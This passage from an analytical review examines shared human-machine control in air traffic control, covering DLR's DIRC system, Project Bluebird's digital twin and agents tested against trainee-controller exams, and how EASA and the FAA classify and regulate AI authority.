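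This negotiation is limited, since DIRC can make a request and the controller can grant or refuse it, but neither can persuade the other. A language model might make a fuller exchange possible. *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (2025) examines that idea and identifies several limitations through an analysis of failures.

Diedrich used an expert workshop to compare ways of returning flights in three situations: a conflict that DIRC can't solve, a failure of the part that manages levels, and a pilot's request for a new level. One recommendation is to return both aircraft in a conflict together, which avoids the double solution of the crossing example. The experts also saw no advantage in sharing control of one aircraft, for example when DIRC can still turn it but the human has to assign its level. A countdown before the handover was useful.

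The data link affects how early the countdown should start. In the crossing example, separation will be lost in 4 minutes 42 seconds. If DIRC sends B a turn instruction and waits the usual 2 minutes for a reply that never comes, 2 minutes 42 seconds remain, and the short-term alert will sound in 42 seconds. The controller then has to understand the conflict, choose a solution and radio the pilot. DIRC would do better to warn the controller when it sends the message than when the reply fails to arrive.

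Eurocontrol's plans for ARGOS, which Diedrich quotes, take a different approach. If an aircraft loses its data link or does not carry out a clearance within two minutes, the situation should stay safe for a set period while the controller takes over. This gives the controller time even if the warning comes late, but it rules out any solution that depends on a quick response.

### The screen between human and machine

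The controller works with DIRC through HI-DIRC, an interface on a second screen beside the radar display. *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* (Tyburzy, Jameel et al., 2024) describes a screen that lists the aircraft DIRC controls and the instructions it has sent. The controller can take over a flight from this screen, and a separate area shows requests for approval or transfer.

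A list of past instructions does not show what DIRC will do next. Controllers who tried the first design asked to see DIRC's next action and a countdown to it, much as the controllers at Maastricht had wanted to see where a climb would begin. They also found the conflict alarm too dramatic and not detailed enough. *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control* (Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that working controllers from Germany and Austria responded well to a later, functioning prototype in a workshop. The workshop assessed whether the interface was easy to use, but not whether people control traffic safely with it.

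A second screen also draws attention away from the radar. Böhm and colleagues compared a design based on flight strips, which present each flight as a line of text, with a separate display that copied the radar picture and added DIRC's plan. (They had dropped a third, speech-based design because the sound disturbed controllers' concentration.) Four controllers and six other experts dealt with three requests from DIRC, then looked for a change in the traffic picture on the main screen. They took about 19 seconds per request with either design. They preferred the separate display and glanced between the screens less often with it, 1.2 times on average against 2.9 with the strips.

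Böhm and colleagues interpret fewer glances as better understanding, but it could also mean that people looked at the traffic less. Participants missed about a third of the changes with both designs, although the main picture was a still image and they had nothing else to do. With the separate display, they noticed changes less often than with the strips after a conflict (88 per cent against 100) and after a request for a direct route (38 against 56), but more often after an emergency (63 against 44). With ten people, these differences may be due to chance. The participants suggested putting DIRC's information on the radar display itself, which seems sensible.

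DLR's *LOKI* also describes machine learning methods for detecting a controller's fatigue and attention from gaze and performance data, so that the system can adapt to the user. DLR's accounts of DIRC do not describe it using such measurements to divide the traffic. If it did, the objections to implicit allocation in Valenciennes suggest that the controller would need to be able to refuse the division.

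Controllers' main reservation was that they did not expect DIRC to cope with complex situations, which they preferred to handle themselves. To address this, the project has DIRC return such flights to the human with a reason and lets the human override it at any time. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) adds that trust requires clear information about the system's limits, suitable training and the gradual introduction of new functions.

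These measures give the controller power over DIRC, but he must still monitor it. In the concept Böhm and colleagues describe, he controls his own flights and oversees DIRC's. No human colleague checks his work, so the four-eye principle depends on him and DIRC detecting each other's mistakes. Hunger and colleagues cite Überlingen to show the danger of leaving one person alone with a heavy workload. DLR's concept would give that person far more help than the Zurich controller had, but he would depend on that help continuing to work.

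### The 25 per cent

In June 2026, DLR announced that human and digital controllers together had managed up to 25 per cent more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, a preview of its trade fair exhibits, puts the same result at 125 per cent of declared capacity, handled "safely and efficiently" in exercises with European controllers. These two announcements are the only support for the figure, and neither names a study or gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs, the comparison condition, workload or errors.

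The source may be a validation study with controllers that Bruder and colleagues had planned for autumn 2025. The twelve-controller trial also used traffic above 80 per cent of capacity, but Hunger and Materne describe a digital controller as a later step, so the trial is not evidence for DIRC.

The claim is plausible. In a sector with a capacity of 60 flights an hour, 125 per cent is 75 flights. If DIRC handled 35 per cent of them, the share of work that Engel and colleagues assume, the human would be left with about 49. That is close to the 48 flights, or 80 per cent of capacity, that single controllers managed in 2023, although they did not also have to oversee another 26.

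The figure is a maximum ("up to"), and even if accurate, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from DIRC. Diedrich notes that a sector's capacity depends partly on its equipment and on how busy the radio is. DIRC sends its instructions by data link, which would reduce radio traffic even if a human made the decisions. To isolate DIRC's contribution, DLR would have to give two human controllers the same data link and the same 75 flights.

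The figure also does not cover failures. If DIRC stopped working at 125 per cent, one person would have to handle 75 flights an hour, over 50 per cent more than the single controllers handled in 2023. Hunger and colleagues list the failure of support systems among the open questions, along with weather, military areas and neighbouring sectors that each have only one controller.

### What it might save

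Engel and colleagues estimated whether DIRC would pay for itself across Europe. They assume that DIRC takes on 35 per cent of the workload. They call this estimate conservative and base it on tests in which, by their account, one controller supported by DIRC handled 80 per cent of a sector's maximum traffic. But those tests were the 2023 trial, which used only the assistance tools and so did not measure how much of the workload DIRC would take on.

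| Item | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on staff | 35% of the €1.6 billion a year that en-route controllers cost | €560 million a year |
| Savings on delays | 35% of the €900 million a year in delays caused by limited control capacity and staffing | €360 million a year |
| Investment | 1 to 4% of the control organisations' annual revenue of €9.8 billion | €98 to 393 million in total |

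The second estimate appears to contain an error, since 35 per cent of €900 million is €315 million. The two savings also can't both be achieved in full, because a controller who leaves the payroll can't staff an extra sector to reduce delays.

The investment estimate is probably too low. The range of 1 to 4 per cent is a rule of thumb for business management software, including its running costs over five to ten years. Germany's air traffic control organisation alone spent €300 million on its latest control system. Yet even if DIRC cost ten times the upper estimate, or €3.9 billion over ten years, the staff savings would be larger, at €5.6 billion, if the 35 per cent figure is right.

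Less work does not necessarily mean fewer controllers. If DIRC takes over 35 per cent of a two-person team's work, about 1.3 people's work remains, which is still too much for one. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that sectors would have to be reorganised or given less space and traffic before a single controller with DIRC could run them. Smaller sectors would mean more sectors to staff and more handovers between them, which would offset some of the work saved.

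If one person with DIRC could safely handle 125 per cent of today's capacity, this problem would disappear and the savings could be larger than estimated. A control centre would still need enough people to take over when DIRC failed, and Engel and colleagues do not include the cost of keeping them available.

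## Project Bluebird: testing a machine controller by the standards set for trainees

Project Bluebird, a British research programme, has concentrated on whether a machine can control traffic well enough to pass the exam that trainee controllers take. Its partners are NATS, the company that controls most of the UK's airspace, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the University of Exeter. Early on, NATS described the goal as a system that would direct part of the airspace alongside controllers in live trials, which would have been a world first. Elsewhere, NATS says more cautiously that the project's programs could help controllers and potentially advise them.

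### A digital twin of London's airspace

A digital twin is a simulation that draws on data from the real system it copies. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the London Area Control Centre and its 32 sectors. The twin uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including flight plans, controllers' clearances and radar positions about every six seconds. The user chooses which sectors to simulate. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths, but once an aircraft comes under the control of a simulated sector, the twin calculates its movement, and a person or a program can give the aircraft instructions. The project calls such a program an agent.

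An agent receives each aircraft's position, level, heading, speed and flight plan, as well as the level and place at which the aircraft should enter the next sector. It can issue eleven types of instruction, covering headings, direct routes, levels, speeds, rates of climb or descent, and the change to the next sector's frequency. It receives a wind forecast but not the actual wind conditions. A simple program simulates the pilots, who can respond late or misunderstand an instruction.

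Controllers don't know exactly how heavy an aircraft is or how its pilot will fly a descent, so the same clearance can lead to quite different trajectories. The twin reproduces this by adding random variation to BADA, Eurocontrol's standard model of aircraft performance. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, give the equation behind it. Without a correction for temperature, it is

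rate of climb = f × (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight

where f is the share of the surplus power that goes into gaining height rather than speed. When drag exceeds thrust, the rate is negative and the aircraft descends. For descents, the twin replaces BADA's drag with

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ(h) is the average drag at height h, learned from recorded flights. The curves φ describe the main ways in which flights differ from that average, and the numbers α set how strongly one flight shows each difference. For every simulated aircraft, the twin draws the α values at random from a distribution fitted to flights of the same type. It varies airspeed in the same way, and in a climb it varies thrust instead of drag. Suppose an aircraft has 15 units of thrust and 60 of drag. If the draw adds 10 per cent to the drag, the difference grows from 45 units to 51, and the aircraft descends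 13 per cent faster at the same airspeed. (The numbers are invented.)

With every α set to zero, the model gives a single, most likely trajectory that agents and controllers can use as a prediction. For descending Boeing 737-800s in one week of July 2019, its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. This may overstate the twin's accuracy, because Keane and colleagues report that its training data came from July to September 2019, which includes that week. Even the smaller error, if it lasted, would exceed the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation in less than two minutes.

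### How the Future Capabilities Agent chooses a clearance

The project has developed five agents. Some use written rules or search for good solutions, and others use machine learning. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe one of them, Agent Mallard, in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. They designed it for a future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed routes by satellite navigation, with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side of each route. Aircraft stay within 1 mile of their lane, so two aircraft in opposite outer lanes are at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 miles apart. Mallard chooses among a few lanes, levels and speeds instead of dozens of headings.

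It begins by giving every aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic. It then simulates the next hour, including aircraft due to enter within 15 minutes. It repeats the simulation with different winds, with slow pilots, and with a 15-minute loss of radio contact during which aircraft carry on without new instructions. A set of plans counts as safe only if all aircraft stay separated in every version.

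If the simulation predicts conflicts, Mallard takes the earliest and classifies it by how the two aircraft are moving vertically, the angle between their tracks and their relative speed. This gives 36 types of conflict (4 × 3 × 3). For each type, it has a ranked list of strategies drawn from controllers' expertise, such as changing lanes, descending, climbing or following at the same speed. It turns the first strategy into clearances for the two aircraft, inserts them into the part of each plan that caused the conflict, and simulates the whole sector again.

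Suppose the two aircraft in the crossing example have such lanes, with A flying east and B flying north. Kent and colleagues describe moving both aircraft to the same side for head-on traffic, but this method can also work for crossing traffic. If both move to their left lanes, A has 36.5 miles to the new crossing point and B has 45.5. This 9-mile difference gives a closest distance of 6.4 miles, which is safe in the expected wind. But if a headwind slows A by 5 per cent, the closest distance falls to 4.9 miles and the plan fails.

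Mallard now looks for a second manoeuvre to repair the plan, such as having B descend 1,000 feet. If that puts B in conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard can try a third manoeuvre. After three, it must undo the latest one and try the next strategy on the list. To avoid loops, once it has sent B down, it cannot send B back up until A and B have passed each other.

The search accepts the first complete plan that passes every simulation, and Kent and colleagues acknowledge that this plan may not have the fewest manoeuvres. In the example, if the descent works, both aircraft change lanes and B also descends, although the descent alone would have been enough. A final check to remove unnecessary manoeuvres would help. The limit of three includes unrelated conflicts, so the algorithm as written would fail if four easy ones were predicted at once. The designers say they can raise the limit, but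 that makes the search longer.

Computing time could be a serious obstacle. With six strategies for each conflict, three rounds can produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 revised plans, though Mallard would normally stop well before that. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one simulated hour takes 72 seconds. Mallard is supposed to repeat its whole cycle every few seconds, which would require a much faster simulation. Kent and colleagues publish no timings.

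If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller. This is a reasonable emergency measure, but the controller receives the problem only at that point and has to understand it from the beginning. Nylin and colleagues propose consulting the controller earlier, while a safe alternative remains, which would suit such cases better.

### Logic that a controller can read

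Mallard stores each step of a plan as a condition for starting, an action and a condition for finishing. For the lane change, the steps might be "fly the left lane now, until the aircraft have passed each other" and "then return to the route". Because these conditions refer to the aircraft's positions, the plan still makes sense if the wind delays an aircraft. Anyone wondering why B changed lanes can trace the instruction to a particular conflict, its type and the strategy Mallard selected.

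This record could show why the machine's solution was better than the one the controller had in mind, which MAHALO's explanations did not. If it includes rejected strategies, a controller who would have used only the lane change can see that it failed in a headwind. The record cannot show whether the experts ranked the strategies sensibly, and a chain of three manoeuvres may take too long to read when the sector is busy. Kent and colleagues therefore propose a detailed display for training and a simpler one for live work that shows planned paths, upcoming instructions and clearances ready for the controller to issue. They have built prototypes of both but have not measured how well controllers work with them.

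*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study about the project, describes a very different agent, trained by reinforcement learning. Its neural network has two layers of 64 artificial neurons and about 8,320 adjustable numbers. The input includes the distances and bearings between aircraft, their vertical separation and how far each has strayed from its route. From this the network calculates a probability for each possible turn or change of level. Training in the simulator rewards the agent for keeping aircraft apart and near their routes, and for not giving too many instructions. The training method, Proximal Policy Optimisation, changes the network in small steps so that one bad update doesn't ruin what it has learned.

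Anyone can inspect all 8,320 numbers, but none of them corresponds to a rule such as "turn behind". An unexpectedly sharp turn may be caused by the traffic or by how much weight the designers gave to staying on the route during training. The case study suggests monitoring a second network, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. A sudden fall in this estimate might warn the controller that the situation is getting worse. But lower expected reward is not the same as danger, so researchers would have to establish how the two are related.

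A learned agent also has advantages, because it does not need a long search before each instruction and can find manoeuvres outside a predefined library. Some of these are unwelcome, such as a stream of tiny corrections that no controller would read out over the radio. Kent and colleagues mention a technique from the same project that combines these corrections into a single instruction. Mallard uses familiar manoeuvres but depends on fixed routes, and its designers would hand control back to people or other tools when severe weather makes those routes unusable.

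### Why counting losses of separation is not enough

The twin records losses of separation, fuel used and instructions issued, which are the obvious measures for grading an agent. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue that these measures miss much of what instructors mean by good control, and above all by safety. Trainees learn to ensure separation, so that aircraft remain safe even if the controller gives no further instructions.

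Suppose an aircraft at flight level 310 needs to climb to 370, and another is crossing its path at 340. The first aircraft is predicted to pass 350 before the two meet, so a program could clear it straight to 370. A trainee should stop the climb at 330 until the tracks no longer conflict, because the aircraft might climb slowly or the radio might fail. If the aircraft climbs as predicted, both methods avoid a loss of separation, but the program's method depends on that prediction being right.

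The count is especially misleading in the exam, because the twin copies the training college's simulator, in which aircraft performance is predictable, instead of using its own random trajectories. Carvell and colleagues plan scenarios with more realistic uncertainty for later versions. Until then, an agent with a good prediction model can leave little margin for error, and only an instructor might notice.

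### From the trainee syllabus to Machine Basic Training

NATS trainees spend five months on a basic course in which they control about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. British regulations set the course's objectives, and the researchers identified 39 that instructors assess through practical work. In 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors, they turned these into descriptions of what a machine should do. The result, Machine Basic Training, lets agents use the practice exercises freely but keeps the exam exercises hidden, as the college does with its trainees.

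In the exam, an agent controls traffic in three half-hour runs while an instructor watches. For each run, the instructor writes a report and grades every competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no pass mark. A small isolated error may not matter, but a repeated one usually does. To pass, a candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency.

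Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, have taken the exam. Hawk follows two sets of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. One set keeps aircraft apart, and the other shortens their routes and gets them to their cruising levels. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and levels, then repeatedly varies the plans and keeps the better ones. Neither is a learned controller in the way the reinforcement learning agent is, although NATS describes the project's agents in general as learning from traffic scenarios.

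The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a fixed requirement. It scored lower than Hawk for controlling technique, since its search favoured efficient paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach. In the first round, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit levels, and one of these errors affected two sectors above. It also tended to plan only a short way ahead. After its developers revised it to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, all the aircraft in the second round reached their exit levels.

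Neither agent had a loss of separation in any exercise, but the assessor noted several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. For Hawk, the comments list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. This is the strongest evidence for using instructors, because a count of separation losses would have missed the agents' main weakness.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, NATS researcher Richard Cannon gives another reason why one agent failed in the first round. The team had to limit how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could work in real time, and it then struggled with longer-term planning and teamwork. Cannon doesn't say which agent this was, but he considers its design sound and blames a lack of processing power. He may be right, but speed is still part of competence, because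 a controller needs a solution while there is time to use it.

Hawk's improvement is encouraging, though its size is uncertain. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, and the developers had detailed reports from the first round. If the second round used the same exercises, some of the improvement may not carry over to others.

To check whether instructors agree with one another, the researchers also had at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This agreement seems moderate, though Carvell and colleagues call it strong. A difference of one grade on a single run could easily reflect which instructor was grading. Instructors were about as consistent when grading machines as when grading people,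 which supports using the same standard for both.

Pepper and colleagues write that current agents are nearing human performance in routine scenarios. That seems generous when the best agent examined still fails on safety, and a human who passes this exam is only ready for more advanced training. Mallard has not yet taken the full exam, but it resolved conflicts in a small number of early tests, and controllers who reviewed its logic found it broadly familiar. The case study on the reinforcement learning agent describes a hypothetical scenario in which the agent has passed the exam and entered a supervised live trial, but the results reported for 2025 cover only rules-based and optimisation-based agents.

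### Competent alone, untested beside a colleague

The exam tests the machine as the only controller in its sector and leaves out much of what controllers do with other people. The machine sends clearances through software, so nobody grades its radio communication. Agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance, and the exam excludes resolving conflicts by negotiating with a neighbour. It also excludes human factors, which for trainees include how they respond to their own mistakes. These omissions make the exam practical for a machine, but we would learn most about shared control by testing the parts left out.

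In the twin, a person can work with an agent by controlling a neighbouring sector, taking over a single aircraft or looking at the agent's plans, if it provides them. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reports that controllers and AI systems have directed virtual aircraft together there. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe such a trial with recorded traffic. An agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the London Upper sector above it. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance.

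| Test | Who controlled the traffic | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Basic Training | The agent, with an instructor watching | None |
| Reviews of Mallard | Controllers discussed its solutions to example conflicts | Discussion of its logic only |
| London Middle and Upper | An agent below, controllers above | Across a sector boundary |
| Planned shadow trial | Controllers in reality, an agent in the twin | None |

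The trial with two sectors is the closest to shared control. If the agent misses the exit level for an aircraft climbing out of London Middle, it gets a lower grade and the controller of the upper sector has to deal with the result. But the human and the agent each had authority over their own airspace, as neighbouring human controllers do. The harder cases in the Delft experiments arose when human and machine controlled different aircraft in the same sector. The Turing Institute called the Bluebird results "promising" but did not report workload, errors or the number of controllers.

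Training machines to a human standard could still make them easier for controllers to work with. MAHALO tried to match individual controllers' preferences, whereas the basic course teaches methods that all NATS trainees learn. Any controller should find an agent that uses those methods easier to predict. Ensuring separation also matters if the machine fails. The Delft machine cleared its flights only to levels where it predicted no conflict for 8 minutes. Mallard's check for lost radio contact covers 15 minutes without instructions. That would give a controller more time to take over, but the check doesn't show whether he could understand a full sector in that time.

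An agent can have good technique and still leave it unclear whether it or the human controller should act. Mallard plans for both aircraft in a conflict, so on its own it would not delay A and B for separate, incompatible reasons. If a controller in the same sector instructs A, Mallard can account for this in its next cycle. But Kent and colleagues don't describe a way for the controller to tell Mallard what he intends before he acts. If he has decided to turn A and is waiting for the right moment, Mallard may already be sending a clearance to B. A useful joint exam would include such situations, have the controller change his mind or take back one of the two aircraft, and grade the controller and Mallard together as well as Mallard alone.

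### What a shadow trial can reveal

In a shadow trial, the machine receives live traffic data but instructs only simulated aircraft, while controllers continue to direct the real ones. Bluebird planned such a trial for 2026, to compare an agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty. According to Karp and Iannotta, data would leave the operations room through a one-way connection, so nothing from the experiment could get back in.

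A live trial is a good test of whether an agent can cope with ordinary traffic and keep up in real time. Live data are also less tidy than historical records. Keane and colleagues list delayed updates, duplicate identifiers and gaps in radar tracks among the problems to check for. The control system may also record a "descend when ready" clearance as "descend now". With old data, the researchers can correct this by checking when the aircraft began to descend, but in a live trial the descent hasn't happened yet. They want the twin to warn agents when its predictions are no longer trustworthy, and suggest that an agent could give up control in response.

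Comparing the agent with the controllers becomes harder as the trial goes on. Once the agent gives an instruction that differs from the controllers', the simulated aircraft leaves its real path, and the two sides face different traffic. Controllers in neighbouring sectors also respond only to the real aircraft. The twin might therefore show few conflicts partly because the agent passed problems to neighbours who could not react.

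A more basic limit is that the controller and the agent never share control of the same traffic. In the crossing example, suppose the controller delays B and the agent delays A. Both the real and the simulated aircraft pass safely, so the trial records two successes, although the two instructions together would have cancelled out. Researchers could combine both sets of instructions in a later simulation and count such clashes, which would at least show where human and machine tend to choose incompatible solutions. They still could not observe how the controller would respond to a machine's clearance, how closely he would monitor the machine, or how well he could take over from it.

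The case study on the learned agent outlines a possible next step, a live trial in which the agent would recommend clearances for a single sector and the controller would decide which ones to issue by radio. This would finally put both in the same control loop, with the agent's recommendations passing through the controller. The case study warns that even an agent that only advises can turn the controller into a passive monitor over time, and that explanations meant to keep the controller involved also take up the controller's attention.

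It is unclear whether the shadow trial has taken place. Keane and colleagues (2026) still describe it as an aim, and say the project had recently gained access to live data but was still developing the twin's ability to use them. The project was due to finish in 2026, and its partners do not appear to have published a report or result of the trial by early October. (When Cannon mentions a "live trial" in the CANSO interview, he means the first exam.) NATS (2026) reports that BLADE, a platform developed from the twin's technology, helped to assess human applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

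## How European and American regulators divide authority

A regulator would have to accept the arrangement before one of Bluebird's agents could share a real sector with a controller. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has described possible arrangements in some detail. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), the second issue of its concept paper, sorts systems by how much authority the human keeps. The FAA in the United States has published general principles instead of classes, including one to treat AI as a computer, not as a human.

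### From assistance to advanced automation

EASA defines authority as the ability to decide without the other side's approval. The last column of the table compares EASA's classes with air traffic control systems. EASA did not make these comparisons, and some of the systems contain no machine learning, which the 2024 classes require.

| Class | What the system does | Human's authority | Comparable system |
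|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A display of predicted conflicts |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the human choose what to do | Full | MAHALO's proposed headings |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the human's direction | Full | STAR sending a delegated instruction |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | DIRC taking and returning flights as traffic changes |
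| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, and the human steps in after an alert | Limited | The third stage of ARGOS, with a controller standing by |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no human involved | Not applicable | The same stage with nobody standing by |

A system is 1B rather than 1A if it helps the controller choose a course of action. A display of how close two aircraft will pass is 1A, while a proposed heading is 1B, even if the controller can only accept or change it.

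EASA distinguishes 1B from 2A by whether the system carries out the decision. STAR is 1B if the controller reads its instruction over the radio, but 2A if STAR sends the instruction itself, even though the controller made the decision. EASA also allows automatic decisions in 2A, provided that the human monitors them and can override every one. EASA notes that a Level 1 system may sometimes act automatically too, which blurs the boundary, but an applicant in doubt must assume the higher class.

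At Level 2, the controller can intervene in any decision or action. At Level 3A, the controller can override the system only when safety requires it, and normally waits for an alert before doing so.

A system's class is based on the most it can do, so it does not vary with the traffic or the time of day. DIRC would keep the same class even on a quiet night when it only gave advice.

The software assurance level is a separate scale that reflects how serious a failure would be. EASA currently accepts supervised learning only outside the two strictest levels used in air traffic management, and it accepts unsupervised learning, which works without labelled examples, only at the least strict level. A machine-learning system could therefore fit the description of 2B and still have no route to approval, because its errors could be too dangerous.

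### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA draws its most important distinction for shared control within Level 2. In cooperation, the machine helps the human reach their own goal. The designers decide beforehand who does which task, and the machine reports what it is doing. The human and machine do not need shared situational awareness, and communication is secondary.

In collaboration, human and machine work together towards a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks in real time. To do this, they have to share their awareness of the situation and communicate well. EASA uses "awareness" for ease of reading, and acknowledges that a machine has only a representation of the situation. Of the two arrangements, only collaboration would count as cooperation in Hoc's sense.

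Cooperation and collaboration differ most clearly in how tasks move. In EASA's terms, a system's allocation scheme is all the tasks it could receive, and its allocation pattern is the tasks it has at a given moment. The scheme is fixed in both classes, but the pattern is predefined in cooperation and dynamic in collaboration. The simpler version of DIRC, which always controls the aircraft above flight level 365, is therefore closer to cooperation, and the version that returns difficult flights to the controller is closer to collaboration.

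EASA adds a rule that the human and the machine may never have the same task at once. Whether this prevents the double solution in the crossing example depends on how the designer defines a task. If the task is "resolve the conflict between A and B", only one side can have it, and the other leaves both aircraft alone. If the tasks are "control A" and "control B", each side can have one, and their detours can cancel out without either side breaking the rule. An applicant who divides the traffic by flight would therefore need a further rule for conflicts between a human-controlled aircraft and a machine-controlled one.

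### What the controller has to know, and when he can intervene

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results. The level of detail and the timing must suit the person receiving it. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detailed information about how the model works internally. A controller needs enough information to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done.

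Timing is the harder requirement to meet in a sector, because even a complete explanation of why aircraft B should turn comes too late if the controller has already instructed aircraft A.

The controller has the right to override the system throughout Level 2. In 2A, the controller can cross-check every decision before it takes effect. In 2B, the system makes some decisions relatively independently, but the controller can still intervene in every action. "Partial authority" therefore means the system can act without prior approval, and the controller can stop it only if he notices in time.

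### From guidance to binding rules

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, applies to air traffic control indirectly. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including effective human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the detailed aviation rules must take these requirements into account when an AI system is a safety component. A company that sells a conflict resolution system would therefore meet the requirements through aviation rules and deal with aviation authorities.

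Some of those rules already cover shared control in a general way. Regulation 2017/373 requires air traffic service providers to assess the safety of any change to their "functional system", which includes people and procedures as well as equipment. A provider that introduced a machine controller would have to assess the new division of work along with the software.

As a step towards more specific rules, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, this work builds on the 2024 guidance, so the classes above are its starting point. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it provides a generic framework, and EASA planned a second proposal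 in 2026 to apply the framework in the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities does not mention the second proposal among the agency's recent work (EASA, 2026).

EASA published a draft third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit base of knowledge. The 2024 guidance did not cover reinforcement learning, so it excluded MAHALO's optimising agent and one of Bluebird's agents. The draft also adds a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background, without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.

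*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, reports two changes that bear on authority. The term "human-AI teaming", which covered all of Level 2 in 2024, now means only collaboration. For Level 3, EASA distinguishes remote oversight, where the system alerts a person who then intervenes, from delegated oversight, where a second, independent system takes over monitoring. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight, but this is harder to accept for delegated oversight because a machine does the monitoring.

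None of this is binding yet. The concept paper is guidance, the third issue is a draft, and the specifications are a proposal.

### The FAA's warning against personification

The FAA released its roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. The Air Current describes it as a 31-page "living document" with seven guiding principles, in line with an emerging industry consensus. One principle is "Avoid Personification". Halldale's *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes the accompanying instruction to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The FAA regards simulated assistants such as Siri and Alexa as marketing tools that do not help assure safety. It links the principle to accountability, and JDA Solutions' *FAA's ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future* quotes the roadmap's call for a clear assignment of responsibility.

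EASA, by contrast, illustrates 2B with a "virtual co-pilot" that shares tasks with the pilot and discusses strategy in natural language.

Thinking of the machine as a team member helps a designer. Two people who share a sector need to know each other's intentions, so EASA's account of collaboration includes requirements for communication, a common view of the situation and a way to reassign tasks. A designer who sees Bluebird's Mallard purely as a tool may be satisfied once its solutions are good, but one who imagines it as the planner will notice that the controller cannot tell it that he is about to turn aircraft A.

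Comparing the machine to a human colleague is misleading when something goes wrong. A human colleague holds a licence, can explain his actions to an investigator and can lose his job. If a machine turns the wrong aircraft, talking about the machine's mistake can obscure the people who chose its training data, set its safety margin or accepted its test results. A controller may also expect the machine to have a colleague's other abilities, such as noticing worry in a pilot's voice.

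The word "tool" can also mislead, because it implies that the user is responsible for whatever the tool does. That is fair for a display that measures the distance between two aircraft, but much less so for a system that chooses the aircraft, calculates the turn and sends the instruction before the controller has read about it.

The FAA and EASA differ less in practice than in vocabulary. Although EASA writes about human-machine teams, it keeps the human accountable at Levels 1 and 2. A designer could also give a system a shared display of intentions without calling it a colleague. The FAA's language seems better for assigning responsibility, while EASA's requirements seem better for deciding what to build.

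The FAA and EASA are also similarly cautious about systems that keep learning in service. According to Airways, the FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI because the two raise different safety problems. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that are frozen when EASA approves them, so it would not cover a system that kept learning each controller's habits on the job.

### SMART: moving traffic before it reaches the sector

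The FAA's first prominent use of AI in traffic management avoids most of these difficulties because the system does not control aircraft. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) went into limited use on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* puts the cost at $875 million, which covers a 12-year contract with the company Air Space Intelligence for SMART and a second system, Flow Management Data & Services.

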